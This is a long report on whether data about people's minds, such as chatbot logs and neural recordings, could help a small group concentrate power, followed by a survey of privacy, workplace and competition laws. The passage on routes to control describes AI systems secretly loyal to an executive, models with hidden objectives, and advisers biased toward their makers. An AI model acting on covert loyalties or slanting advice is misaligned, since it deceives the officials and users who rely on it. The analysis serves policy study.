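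Victims may also stay quiet. Vastaamo's extortionist wrote to thousands of people, so some were bound to go to the police. But a judge who received a single discreet message would have to reveal her secret to report it. Even without a message, she might rule more cautiously because she remembers what she once typed, and no one could be prosecuted for that.

Exposure sometimes works quickly. In December 2022 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, admitted that employees had obtained data from journalists' accounts while trying to find out who was leaking company information to them. It dismissed four people. The reporters' own work had exposed this within months, and ByteDance did not control their publication.

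Exposure took much longer at the FBI. The Church Committee found that many illegal or abusive intelligence operations stopped only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to. Even in the mid-1970s, GAO, which audits government spending for Congress, complained that the Attorney General had denied it proper access to the FBI's investigative files. A private company could not normally refuse access like this if a court ordered it. But it might escape scrutiny if the officials who should investigate it were getting useful information from it. Hoover gave such information to presidents of both parties, and the committee concluded that this strengthened the FBI's position.

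The restraint would also weaken if a company or its owner had little left to lose. A healthy firm has a reputation to protect, but one facing bankruptcy or a forced break-up might take a risk it would otherwise have refused. An owner facing prison might do the same even if the company was thriving.

Hoover's staff sometimes left evidence despite their orders. In 1967 a White House aide told Cartha DeLoach, a senior FBI official, that President Johnson wanted no record of a request for information about officials linked to the prosecution of a former Johnson aide. DeLoach wrote a memo about the request anyway, and Senate investigators later found the memo. An owner of data about people's minds who searched it alone, using software that kept no log, would not depend on staff to keep the search secret.

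## From advantage over individuals to lasting control of institutions

Presidents and executives depend on helpers who can refuse, delay, leak or keep a record, as DeLoach did with his memo. Some researchers in AI governance argue that this dependence does much to keep power from concentrating in a few hands, and that AI could end it. They say little about data on minds in particular. Such data could help a small group manage officials, opponents and protesters, but the most extreme scenarios don't require it.

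### Why rulers have needed other people

In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours article for people choosing a career, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar argues that AI could let a small group do work that has needed a large workforce. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an organisation has to pay, persuade or frighten workers into cooperating, and the workers can strike or resign. If AI systems could do the work, a small group would not need that cooperation. It could also expand much faster, because copying software takes only chips and electricity, while raising and training a person takes decades.

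A coup can already succeed with few active helpers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But those few succeeded only because the rest of the army did not stop them, so even a small group of plotters needs thousands of other soldiers to stay in their barracks. The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which each unit does what it expects the others to do, so the plotters win once everyone believes they have won.

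*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole societies, but in its version nobody has to plan to seize power. States rely on citizens for taxes, soldiers and everyday compliance, which gives even selfish governments a reason to educate people and listen to them. Companies rely on people as workers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, each company and government has its own reasons to use it, and ordinary people gradually lose their influence. In this account, power may end up with AI systems instead of a small group of people.

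States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar put oil's share of state revenue at roughly 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is the only democracy among them. It may have remained one because its institutions were strong before it found oil, or because it depends on oil less. If AI companies supplied nearly all of a government's revenue, strong institutions would be the only one of these two protections it could still have.

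All of this is a forecast about future systems. Hadshar said in the interview that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

### Three routes to control

Hadshar describes three ways a small group could use an AI workforce to gain political control. She is most worried about combinations of them.

One possibility is a power grab, which Hadshar analyses with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A head of state could have military AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A chief executive could give his company's AI systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to work normally but covertly serve him, and each generation of systems could pass these loyalties on to the next. An attacker could also hack the systems. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though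 Hadshar describes these as basic and easy to detect.

Economic forces could also concentrate power. About half of the world's output, or $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and the owners of AI that did the same work could collect much of that money. In the most extreme scenario, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. If it began with half of the world's output and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 20 years. It would have to keep its technology from spreading and give up some of the gains from trade. Hadshar calls the scenario speculative.

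The remaining route is epistemic interference, which damages people's understanding of events. Hadshar lists four possible causes: secrecy about AI companies' activities, change too fast for people to follow, biased AI advisers, and deliberate persuasion campaigns. She calls this the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would be enough by itself, but it could still stop people from noticing a power grab or objecting to it in time. She thinks it may matter more if AI develops slowly, because influence over beliefs takes time to build.

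Data about minds are most relevant to epistemic interference, but two of its four causes, secrecy and speed, don't involve such data. The sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into four sources helps show where else such data might matter.

| Source of power | What AI labour could change | What data about minds could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | AI writes and selects more of what people read | Knowledge of what persuades people and whom to approach |
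| Economic | Income moves from workers to owners | Better terms with customers and staff, and advertising revenue |
| Military | Fewer soldiers can refuse an order | Help in choosing loyal officers |
| Political | Fewer officials can delay or leak | Profiles of officials, opponents and likely protesters |

People can convert one kind of power into another, as a billionaire does by funding a candidate. But different groups have usually held different kinds of power, and each group can obstruct the others. Data about minds would add least to military power, which matters most in a coup.

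### Lobbying officials one at a time

Hadshar suggests that AI could make an intensive, personal effort to win over each member of Congress, including offers of money and superhuman help with a re-election campaign. Much of this would not require private data. A strong model could analyze a member's votes, speeches, donors and district from public records, and with enough computing power it could do this for all 535 members at once.

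Private conversations could reveal what a legislator has not said in public. She may doubt her party's position on a bill, plan to retire next year, or have a sick child who needs a place in a drug trial. The same argument about tax policy can persuade many people, but an offer works best when it meets a particular need. Private data might therefore help lobbying more than they helped persuasion in experiments, where personalisation made little difference. The FBI's wiretaps in the sugar debate served a similar purpose for the Kennedy administration.

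At least one company appears to have compiled profiles of American politicians. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* is an archive about GoLaxy, a state-aligned Chinese firm that harvests data, builds profiles and spreads AI-written propaganda. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the documents describe profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Axios could not independently verify the documents, and GoLaxy denied the claims. An opinion essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) says the firm's active operations seem to have stayed within the Indo-Pacific region.

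If the documents are genuine, somebody thought such profiles were worth making, but this does not show that the profiles are accurate or that any legislator changed a vote because of them. The case also suggests that an outsider can start this kind of work without a store of conversations like OpenAI's, because GoLaxy, a contractor that harvests data, does not own a leading chatbot. Any extra value of private conversations for lobbying remains conjecture.

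### Advisers that favour their makers

American legislators already rely on AI for part of their work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that both chambers of Congress have cleared members and staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and that the House has also cleared Claude. Staff use chatbots to write speeches, sort letters from constituents, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. The tools could therefore influence legislation, but this is not evidence that their output favours the companies that make them. Offices also choose different assistants, which limits any one company's influence. One representative said she preferred Grok, while a member of her staff preferred Claude.

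Hadshar worries that such advice could favour the company that built the adviser, either because the company trained it to or because nobody checked how its training had skewed it. Her interviewer objected that people already expect ChatGPT to be biased about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people also learned to trust much of what they read on the internet, and that events may soon move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. She worries less about the general public than about journalists and judges, because they are important checks on power.

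Her profile includes an invented example in which a company called Apex AI supplies the computer systems for a council that directs all American AI development. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants about the merger get a persuasive case for it, because the merging companies built most of those assistants. Apex does not need to know what the president or any particular citizen thinks for this to happen.

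A slight bias can have a large effect if many people share the same adviser. Suppose 201 legislators are undecided about a bill, each equally likely to vote either way, and the rest of the chamber is evenly split. If they all consult an adviser that makes each of them 55% likely to vote the way its maker wants, the maker's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 92%. With only 21 undecided legislators, it rises to about 68%. The calculation assumes that legislators otherwise decide independently, which members of the same party seldom do, but it shows how an influence too weak to notice in any one legislator could decide a vote.

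A company could introduce this bias without individual profiles, though profiles would help it avoid people likely to notice. It could also learn from what officials type into its chatbot. A senator who drafts an amendment with the chatbot reveals her plan to the company before most of her colleagues have seen it. If she uses it to prepare for a hearing with the company's chief executive, the company could read her questions in advance. Contracts for official accounts can forbid such uses, but they would not cover an aide who pastes the same draft into a personal account.

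Owners have already skewed chatbots in their own favour, as when Grok suppressed unflattering mentions of Musk. Together with officials' growing reliance on AI, this suggests that biased advice could change what governments do. Knowledge of individual officials might make the bias much more effective, but that is more speculative.

### Picking out opponents and loyal staff

To find out which of 10,000 security officers would refuse an unlawful order, a ruler would need some record of the officers themselves, because computing power and a strong model are not enough. Data about minds seem harder to replace for this purpose than for any other.

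The records need not be very accurate to be useful to a ruler. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 officers would refuse, and a program that reads their messages identifies 80 of them but also flags 990 of the other 9,900. Of the 1,070 people it flags, 93% are innocent. A fair employer could not use such a test, but a ruler willing to harm innocent people could dismiss everyone on the list and reduce the number of refusers from 100 to 20.

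Data could also help plotters choose accomplices. If a plan needs ten helpers and each has a 70% chance of going along, all ten will do so only about 3% of the time. If better knowledge of people's loyalties let the leader find helpers who were 90% likely to go along, the figure would be about 35%. But if AI could replace eight of the original ten, the leader would need only two helpers, and both would go along 49% of the time. In this example, AI labour helps the leader more than better information about people does.

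As machines replace a ruler's helpers, the ruler has fewer people to screen, so data about helpers' loyalty matter less. Data about opponents stay useful for longer, because people outside the government can still sue, publish, organise or vote.

The Stasi screened people by their attitudes. More recently, according to the essay in The Salt Lake Tribune, GoLaxy had maps of Taiwan's government institutions that recorded their political leanings, attitudes towards China and GPS coordinates. It also had profiles of more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people. The company denied giving technical support for activities in Taiwan or Hong Kong.

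It is uncertain how much chat logs would improve on older screening methods. Party membership, public posts and past conduct may already identify most outspoken opponents, but a private conversation could reveal an opponent who has never spoken out in public. A direct admission, such as an officer asking a chatbot whether he could legally refuse to fire on a crowd, would be far more useful than an inference from his personality, since digital twins were only slightly better than chance at ranking pairs of people by their answers.

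### Foreseeing protest

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict civil unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. They argue for this possibility but do not measure it. A simple 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter helps show how knowledge of individuals could help a state do this.

Suppose 100 people are angry with their government. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, a third will join once two are, and so on up to a person who waits for 99 others. All 100 end up protesting. If the police detain the person who would have started, nobody protests. If they detain one person at random, the protest stops growing at the point where that person would have joined, and on average about 50 people take part. The police can therefore suppress the protest much more effectively if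 they know whom to detain, and they could not learn this from an opinion survey that measured only average anger.

The result is fragile, though. Suppose that in a group of 100, two people would protest alone, two more would join once one other person was protesting, two more once two others were, and so on up to 49 others. Detaining any one person would still leave 99 protesters. The police would also need accurate data on many people, and an arrest might make others angry enough to join.

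There is evidence that surveillance can reduce protest without reading minds. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and co-authors found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Cameras identify people and show where they went, which may be enough for police to deter them. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The censors could often recognise that danger from public posts.

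According to Lawfare, GoLaxy has a system that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates false personas, and its operations targeted Hong Kong's protests in 2020. Even if that account is right, it does not show that the operations worked. Chatbot logs might warn a government of protests earlier than public posts do, because people may ask about tear gas or their rights on arrest before they announce that they will march. But it is conjecture that a government could use this warning to stop protests that it could not have stopped with cameras, informers and public posts.

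### The objection from computing power

Data about minds are neither necessary nor sufficient for a small group to take control. Someone sceptical about this whole subject could argue that the scarce inputs are computing power and the best models.

Some ways of gaining power don't require data about people's minds. A commander with a loyal army of drones can seize a capital without knowing what anyone in it thinks, and a company that replaces most of the world's workers can become richer than governments without any chat logs. The Decoder reports that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a list in 2026 of four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance with AI, propaganda personalised over years, and strategic advice from AI. Surveillance and personalised propaganda depend on data about people, but weapons and strategic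 advice could be just as dangerous without such data.

A large store of personal data does not guarantee its owner lasting control of institutions. Google has held the search histories of an enormous number of people for years, yet it lost a US federal court case over its search monopoly in 2024. East Germany's rulers had a police force and far more intimate files, but they lost power in 1989.

A store of data about human minds could make lasting control of institutions more likely even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for that control. Its importance depends on how much it would add for someone who already had strong models and plenty of chips.

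| Use | Could a strong model and ample computing power do it alone? | What private data about minds would add | Support for that addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying officials | Largely, from public records | Private doubts and needs | Unverified reports of profiling; effect conjectural |
| Biased advice | Yes | Tailoring, concealment and early sight of plans | Conjecture |
| Screening opponents and staff | No, it needs some record of each person | Views that people have never made public | Historical use of files; gain from chat logs conjectural |
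| Anticipating protest | Partly, from public posts and cameras | Earlier warning and the likely organisers | Evidence for cameras; conjecture for chat logs |

Hadshar makes the clearest case that data would add to the power of organisations that hold it. In the interview, she described data as a resource that compounds for organisations such as the US government, Google and OpenAI, which can use it to train better models and discover new facts. She expected this to widen the gap between what powerful organisations understand and what everyone else understands. But she was speaking of data in general, and data about people's private lives would be of little use for most of the tasks that would give an AI company a decisive lead, such as designing chips or improving AI itself.

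Data about minds can also help a company pay for computing power. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, which depends partly on what they know about their users, and they spend heavily on data centres. A company could therefore benefit from data about minds even if it never used them to influence officials. But investors and paying customers can also fund computing power, as Anthropic's growth without advertising shows.

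The value of a data store also depends on how far ahead its owner is in AI. A company whose AI could do the work of ten million engineers, while its rivals had nothing comparable, could probably get what it wanted without detailed knowledge of the people in its way. If several companies had equally good models, knowing more about voters or regulators might help one of them win a close decision. So the objection is strongest if a single developer races ahead, and weaker if several stay close together and compete for influence over institutions that still work.

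### Whether people could undo it

The opposite worry is that even a modest advantage could become permanent, because whoever held the data could see opposition coming and stop it. Hadshar gives several reasons to think that AI could make concentrated power unusually hard to reverse. People without jobs could not strike, and ordinary weapons could not defeat an automated army. AI systems could go on following a dictator's wishes after he died. If only one great power remained, no rival could invade it or show its citizens a better way to live. Several powers might also use AI to enforce permanent agreements that kept each in control of its share.

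None of these reasons depends on data about minds, but foresight could strengthen all of them. A government with a 5% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If it could foresee and prevent four out of five of the challenges that would have brought it down, its yearly risk would fall to 1%, and it would have an even chance of lasting about 69 years. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but not permanent. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that anything would last forever, but thinks even ten years of such rule would be bad enough to worry about.

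A government that foresees unrest may still be unable to suppress it, as East Germany's experience shows. The Stasi had warned the leadership about growing discontent, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the police and soldiers gathered there let them pass. The government lacked people willing to fire on the crowd more than it lacked information. An automated security force might have obeyed an order to fire. Data and AI labour are therefore most dangerous in combination, since a government could use the data to decide where to act and the machines to carry out orders that people refused.

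The economist Timur Kuran has offered another reason why the revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise. Many people had hidden their views even from their friends, so nobody knew how many would join a protest until others had started one. A chatbot could expose such hidden views if people told it things they told no one else. But they would probably stop confiding in it once they learned that the government was reading their conversations, and those with the most to hide would stop first, so the government's information would get worse just as the government began to need it.

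A holder could avoid this by keeping its predictions secret and acting on them rarely. It might delay one activist's permit, offer another a job in a distant city and do nothing to the rest. Nobody could easily connect these events, and each would leave the data almost as useful as before. The Stasi preferred to work this way, though it needed thousands of people who could later describe what they had done.

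### Why power may stay spread out

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would lose power without resisting. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes it worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done. If they fear losing their jobs or their say in government, they may form movements, change parties or refuse to use the technology long before that happens. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

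Kulveit and colleagues consider this reply and argue that coordination could fail because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would weaken the people trying to restrain them. Jedlička's historical examples show that societies have often resisted or redirected new technologies, but they cannot show that resistance would succeed against AI. He also expects the conflict itself to be disruptive.

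Hadshar accepts that power may stay distributed. AI may prove worse at persuasion or at improving itself than its developers hope, so that no company gets far ahead. Open competition could give ordinary people assistants nearly as good as those of the rich. Courts and voters could respond in time, and people who want power may hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on them.

Almost everyone has reason to oppose extreme concentration of power, including most of the people who are powerful now, who would lose their positions to an even smaller group. Hadshar does not think this guarantees they will stop it. A war or mass unemployment might distract them, and they might fail to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent loss of power. They might also accept large sums of money not to interfere.

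Some people might prefer concentration because it could reduce other dangers. A single developer would have no competitor pushing it to neglect safety. If only one country had dangerous technology, war between great powers would be less likely, and fewer people could build biological weapons. Hadshar answers that regulation and international agreements could also reduce these risks, and that a struggle to become the only power could make rivals more reckless before anyone won. She thinks the overall effect on other AI risks is unclear.

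Attempts to prevent concentration of power could also backfire. Public warnings might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to do it before someone else does. Hadshar notes that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar danger in having the state distribute the wealth AI creates, because people who live on government payments have little bargaining power if the government turns against them.

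An official who can inspect a company's chat logs for signs of abuse can also search them for critics. If a government took over the logs to keep OpenAI or Google from misusing them, a user's messages about her marriage would be held by an organisation that can also tax, prosecute and imprison her.

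## Laws and ownership arrangements that would limit or spread the power

Governments can limit a data holder's power without taking over its records. They can restrict what data companies collect and how they use it, break up large data stores or open them to rivals, and require companies to delete data. In late 2026 the binding rules were mostly American state laws on brain recordings, prices and work, and European rules on personal data and large platforms. Few of them affected general models that companies had already trained.

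### Laws on neural data

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator, then went to court over an EEG headset he had bought from the American company Emotiv. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, describes the case in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). Girardi's free licence gave him no access to his own recordings. Emotiv kept recordings in its cloud even after customers deleted their accounts, and it could share his for purposes he had never specifically approved. According to Open Forum's *Your brain for sale*, the licence was worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable.

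In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi, partly because Emotiv lacked express consent to use the data for research. No court had ruled against a consumer neurotechnology company on such grounds before. But Chilean judgments bind only the parties, so another customer would have to bring her own case.

American states that regulate neural data have mostly done so by adding it to the "sensitive" category in existing privacy laws. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a law firm's guide to Vermont's version, lists duties to obtain consent, limit what the data is used for and assess risks. Victory's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (2025) shows that definitions vary among the first four states. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), while the other three also cover the peripheral nerves, which connect it to the rest of the body.

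Vermont and Delaware followed in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* notes that only the attorney general can enforce Vermont's privacy law. Delaware's law bans the sale of sensitive data unless it is strictly necessary to provide the product, according to Consumer Reports.

| State | In force | Notable limit or strength |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Covers neural data only if a company uses them, or means to, for identification |
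| California | January 2025 | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | October 2025 | Excludes pupil dilation, movement and breathing; may reach only companies that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Leaves out signals from peripheral nerves |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Bans most sales of sensitive data |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Only the attorney general can enforce it |

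Colorado's law may cover almost nothing, because companies seldom use brain recordings to identify people. Montana added its rule to a genetic privacy law and kept that law's narrow definition of who must comply, possibly by accident. Vermont also passed a separate law recognising rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought, but it contains no means of enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a ban on selling sensitive data such as location and biometrics, calling it "a step too far".

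Congress has passed nothing comparable. The proposed MIND Act would have the FTC report on best practices, gaps in existing law and the powers the agency needs, according to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*. It would not itself restrict companies. The bill had not advanced by May 2026, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine did not expect it to in an election year. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but only case by case, and that it cannot directly regulate medical devices.

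### Limits on inference at work

California's workplace law, AB 1883, reaches further than the neural data laws because part of it applies whatever the source of the data. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect in January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict a worker's emotional state, whether from a camera, typing or messages. It also bars them from using these tools to collect neural data, which it defines as California's privacy law does.

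The bill lost several protections as it moved through the legislature. A May version, summarised in the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1883* (2026), would also have banned inferences from a worker's gait and inferences about legally protected activity, such as organising a union. Later amendments removed workers' right to sue, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of up to $500 for each violation.

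If an employer has a one in ten chance of paying that penalty, its expected cost is $50 per violation. A tool that saves the employer more than $50 per worker might still be worth using, unless a court added punitive damages or counted every reading as a separate violation.

Some of the law's wording is unclear. It bans collecting neural data but exempts surveillance tools that an employer uses "to ensure safety", so a headband that detects drowsy drivers seems to fall under both the ban and the exception. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, has struggled with software that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse. Courts may have to decide whether an empathy score is an inference about her emotional state.

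*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) includes Pillion's story and describes how unions secured the law. They warned Newsom that their support for any presidential campaign would depend on nine AI bills, and he signed seven. An individual call-centre worker could not have negotiated such terms with her employer.

The European Union banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools in February 2025. Its AI Act defines the practice as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The European ban therefore would not cover an employer that judged a worker's mood from the words of her emails, though California's would.

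### Limits on prices and persuasion

Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey were the first states to restrict prices based on personal data, according to States Newsroom's *States begin banning ‘surveillance pricing’ that uses personal data to charge more* (2026). Maryland's law took effect in October 2026. According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, the law bars delivery services and food shops of at least 15,000 square feet from using a customer's data to raise the price she pays for tax-exempt food, but it still allows discounts and loyalty prices.

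The exception for discounts still lets shops personalise prices. A shop could raise the price of eggs from $4 to $5 for everyone and send a $1 coupon to customers whose data suggest that they would otherwise buy elsewhere. The other customers would pay $5, just as if the shop had used their data to charge them more. Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* defends targeted coupons because they can lead to purchases that would not otherwise happen, which increases the total gains from trade. That argument is good if the shelf price stays at $4 but weak if the shop raises it to pay for the coupons.

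New York requires companies to disclose that they have used personal data to set a price, but does not ban the practice. A Colorado bill would have covered individually set wages as well, according to DLA Piper (2026), but Colorado was not among the three states in the August count. California has also extended its antitrust law to pricing algorithms, effective January 2026 according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. That law is aimed at rivals that coordinate through a shared algorithm, not at a company that studies its own customers alone.

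Fewer laws deal with persuasion. Since October 2025 the European Union has restricted the use of personal data to target paid political advertisements. Its AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Neither rule clearly covers a chatbot that slants its answers about a tax its owner dislikes.

### International advice

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It treats neural data as a new category in need of protection. It contains more than 100 recommendations and considers the possibility of companies advertising to people while they dream, according to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* (2025). The Recommendation is not legally binding, so a country can ignore it without breaking a treaty, and a customer cannot sue under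 it.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a non-binding paper on neural data in October 2026. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes the paper's study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. These firms collect and profit from brain data in such different ways that the OECD's analysts doubt a single set of rules would work for all of them. The paper recommends clear legal categories and responsibilities, common standards, secure ways to share data and more international cooperation.

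Jared Genser, a lawyer for the NeuroRights Foundation, noticed that the 16 firms reported dealing with medical-device regulators, but almost none mentioned data protection authorities. Privacy rules may have little effect on a firm that has never heard from the authority that enforces them. Britain's data regulator plans to consult on guidance for neural data in early 2027.

*Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), a September 2026 statement by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argues that governments should look beyond individual records to the whole infrastructure of devices, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data. This addresses concentrated power more directly than consent forms do, since a company can obtain everyone's consent and still own the only system that makes the data useful.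 But the Group admits that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed. Chatbot companies already run similar infrastructure on a far larger scale, and the Group compares the potential of neuro-AI with that of large language models.

### Whether neural data need special rules

Neurorights advocates want the law to single out neural data. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, warn that neurotechnology is eroding the boundary between mental activity and data. *Integrating mental privacy within data protection laws* calls for rules specifically for brain data, like those many countries have for genetic data. Colorado's legislature gave another reason, that people cannot help disclosing information when a device records their nervous system. People who consent to a recording also cannot know what a better decoder will later find in it.

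Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient. Companies can learn about people's mental lives from ordinary data, and many definitions of neural data are too narrow to cover even the relevant bodily signals.

In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), Solove argues that inference undermines two foundations of privacy law, and he sees no easy solution. One foundation is consent. Customers of the American retailer Target knew they were buying unscented lotion and vitamins, but not that Target was using such purchases to work out who was pregnant. The other is the separate category of sensitive data, because a company can infer sensitive facts from data outside that category. If lawmakers extend the category to everything that might reveal such a fact, it will cover nearly all personal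 data.

Muñoz favours rules on how people use neural data, which he argues would protect the people recorded without halting basic research. Researchers who share recordings across state lines currently face several definitions of neural data.

Suppose a lender wants to know which customers worry easily, so that it can offer them expensive loans late at night. One company infers this about a woman from a headset she wears to meditate, and another infers it from her chats. She receives the same loan offer either way, but the legal protection depends on the source of the data and the state. The headset recording counts as neural data in California and Connecticut, but probably not in Colorado, because nobody is using it to identify her. Her chats are not neural data in any of the three states. California treats the conclusion drawn from them as personal information, so she can ask to see it,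 but the extra protection for neural data does not apply.

A rule that banned lenders from using inferred worry to choose or time their offers would apply whether the inference came from a headset or from chats. California's workplace law comes close, although an employer might argue that "worries easily" describes a personality trait rather than an emotional state. The lender example supports Solove and Muñoz, because a law that covers only headsets would leave a company with chat data free to do the same harm, and far more people use chatbots than headsets.

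Rules on use have their own weakness, because they leave the records in place. They are also harder to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a headset sends brain recordings to a server but will struggle more to prove why a lender sent someone an offer at midnight. A ban on harmful uses would not have stopped the thief who took Vastaamo's therapy notes, and a government that wanted to search the records for critics could repeal it. Limits on collection protect people better against those dangers. Neural data laws limit collection and are easier to pass while the industry is small, but they cover a kind of record that so far holds few people's secrets.

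### Keeping stores apart

Competition authorities can block a merger or allow it on condition that the companies keep their data separate. When Google bought the fitness-tracker company Fitbit, it promised the European Commission that for ten years it would not use Europeans' health data from the devices for advertising. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by barring the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without the user's consent. Such rules keep each person's profile smaller even when one company owns several collections of data.

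Undoing a merger is harder than preventing one. In 2020 the FTC sued to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta had bought in 2012 and 2014. The FTC lost in November 2025, when a judge found that Meta did not currently hold a monopoly. The delay supports the argument for keeping the neurotechnology market fragmented now, rather than trying to break up dominant firms later.

Antitrust law is also poorly suited to limiting one person's control over several companies. Its main test for a merger is whether it reduces competition. Musk already controlled both X and xAI when they merged, and they competed with each other very little. A court could separate them again and still leave him in charge of both, unless it also made him sell his shares.

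### Moving an assistant's memory

Portability rules let people take their data to another provider. In the earlier example, the woman stayed with ChatGPT because switching would have cost her $30 in time and trouble and gained her only $24 over a year. If being able to transfer her assistant's memory cut that cost to $10, she would leave. OpenAI would then lose her once its service was worth about 83 cents a month less to her than the rival's, instead of $2.50.

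European data protection law already gives people a right to move data they have provided. Regulators interpret this to include records of people's activity but not the conclusions a company has drawn about them, so a user could take her messages but not necessarily the profile OpenAI built from them. The EU's Data Act gives similar rights over data from connected devices, such as headsets. It also bars the largest platforms from receiving data this way, so the transfers help smaller competitors.

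The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) calls for portability between brain devices, so that a person who spent months training a decoder could take the trained profile to another manufacturer's hardware. Portability matters more here than it does for chat histories, because an implant user may have no other way to speak while she trains a new decoder.

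When a user transfers her data to a second company under a portability law, the first company keeps its copy. Unless she also deletes her old account, both companies will have information about her marriage, and her husband will have had no say in either transfer.

### Sharing data with rivals

A court or regulator can also make a dominant company share data directly with competitors. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its results. He declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymised data on queries, clicks and rankings. Also in January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must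 do this, including whether chatbot providers can receive the data.

Forcing companies to share their data can overcome hoarding. In the earlier example, the small rival would get the records that OpenAI refused to sell, and the rival's customers would get better medical advice. Rivals with better data could also undercut a company that used exclusive knowledge to raise prices.

More holders mean more places where records can leak, though. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with one holder and about 18% with ten. Removing names from the records gives only weak protection. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from her searches.

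Sharing data may also strengthen another large company. At the Google hearings, the head of ChatGPT testified that OpenAI had asked for access to Google's search technology and that Google had refused. If OpenAI could combine Google's records with its users' conversations, Google's lead in search would shrink, but OpenAI would know more about people.

Regulators could reduce this conflict by requiring a company to share the patterns it has learned while keeping individual histories private. For example, they could let rivals test their own medical advice on the company's servers without copying any conversations. Sharing these patterns would spread useful knowledge, but also knowledge of how to persuade people.

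### Bargaining as a group

People could negotiate over their data together, much as workers do over wages. In 2018, Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl proposed organisations to do this, called mediators of individual data. The case for them rests on the data externality. In the earlier example, each person valued her privacy at 10 but accepted 2 because others had already sold their data.

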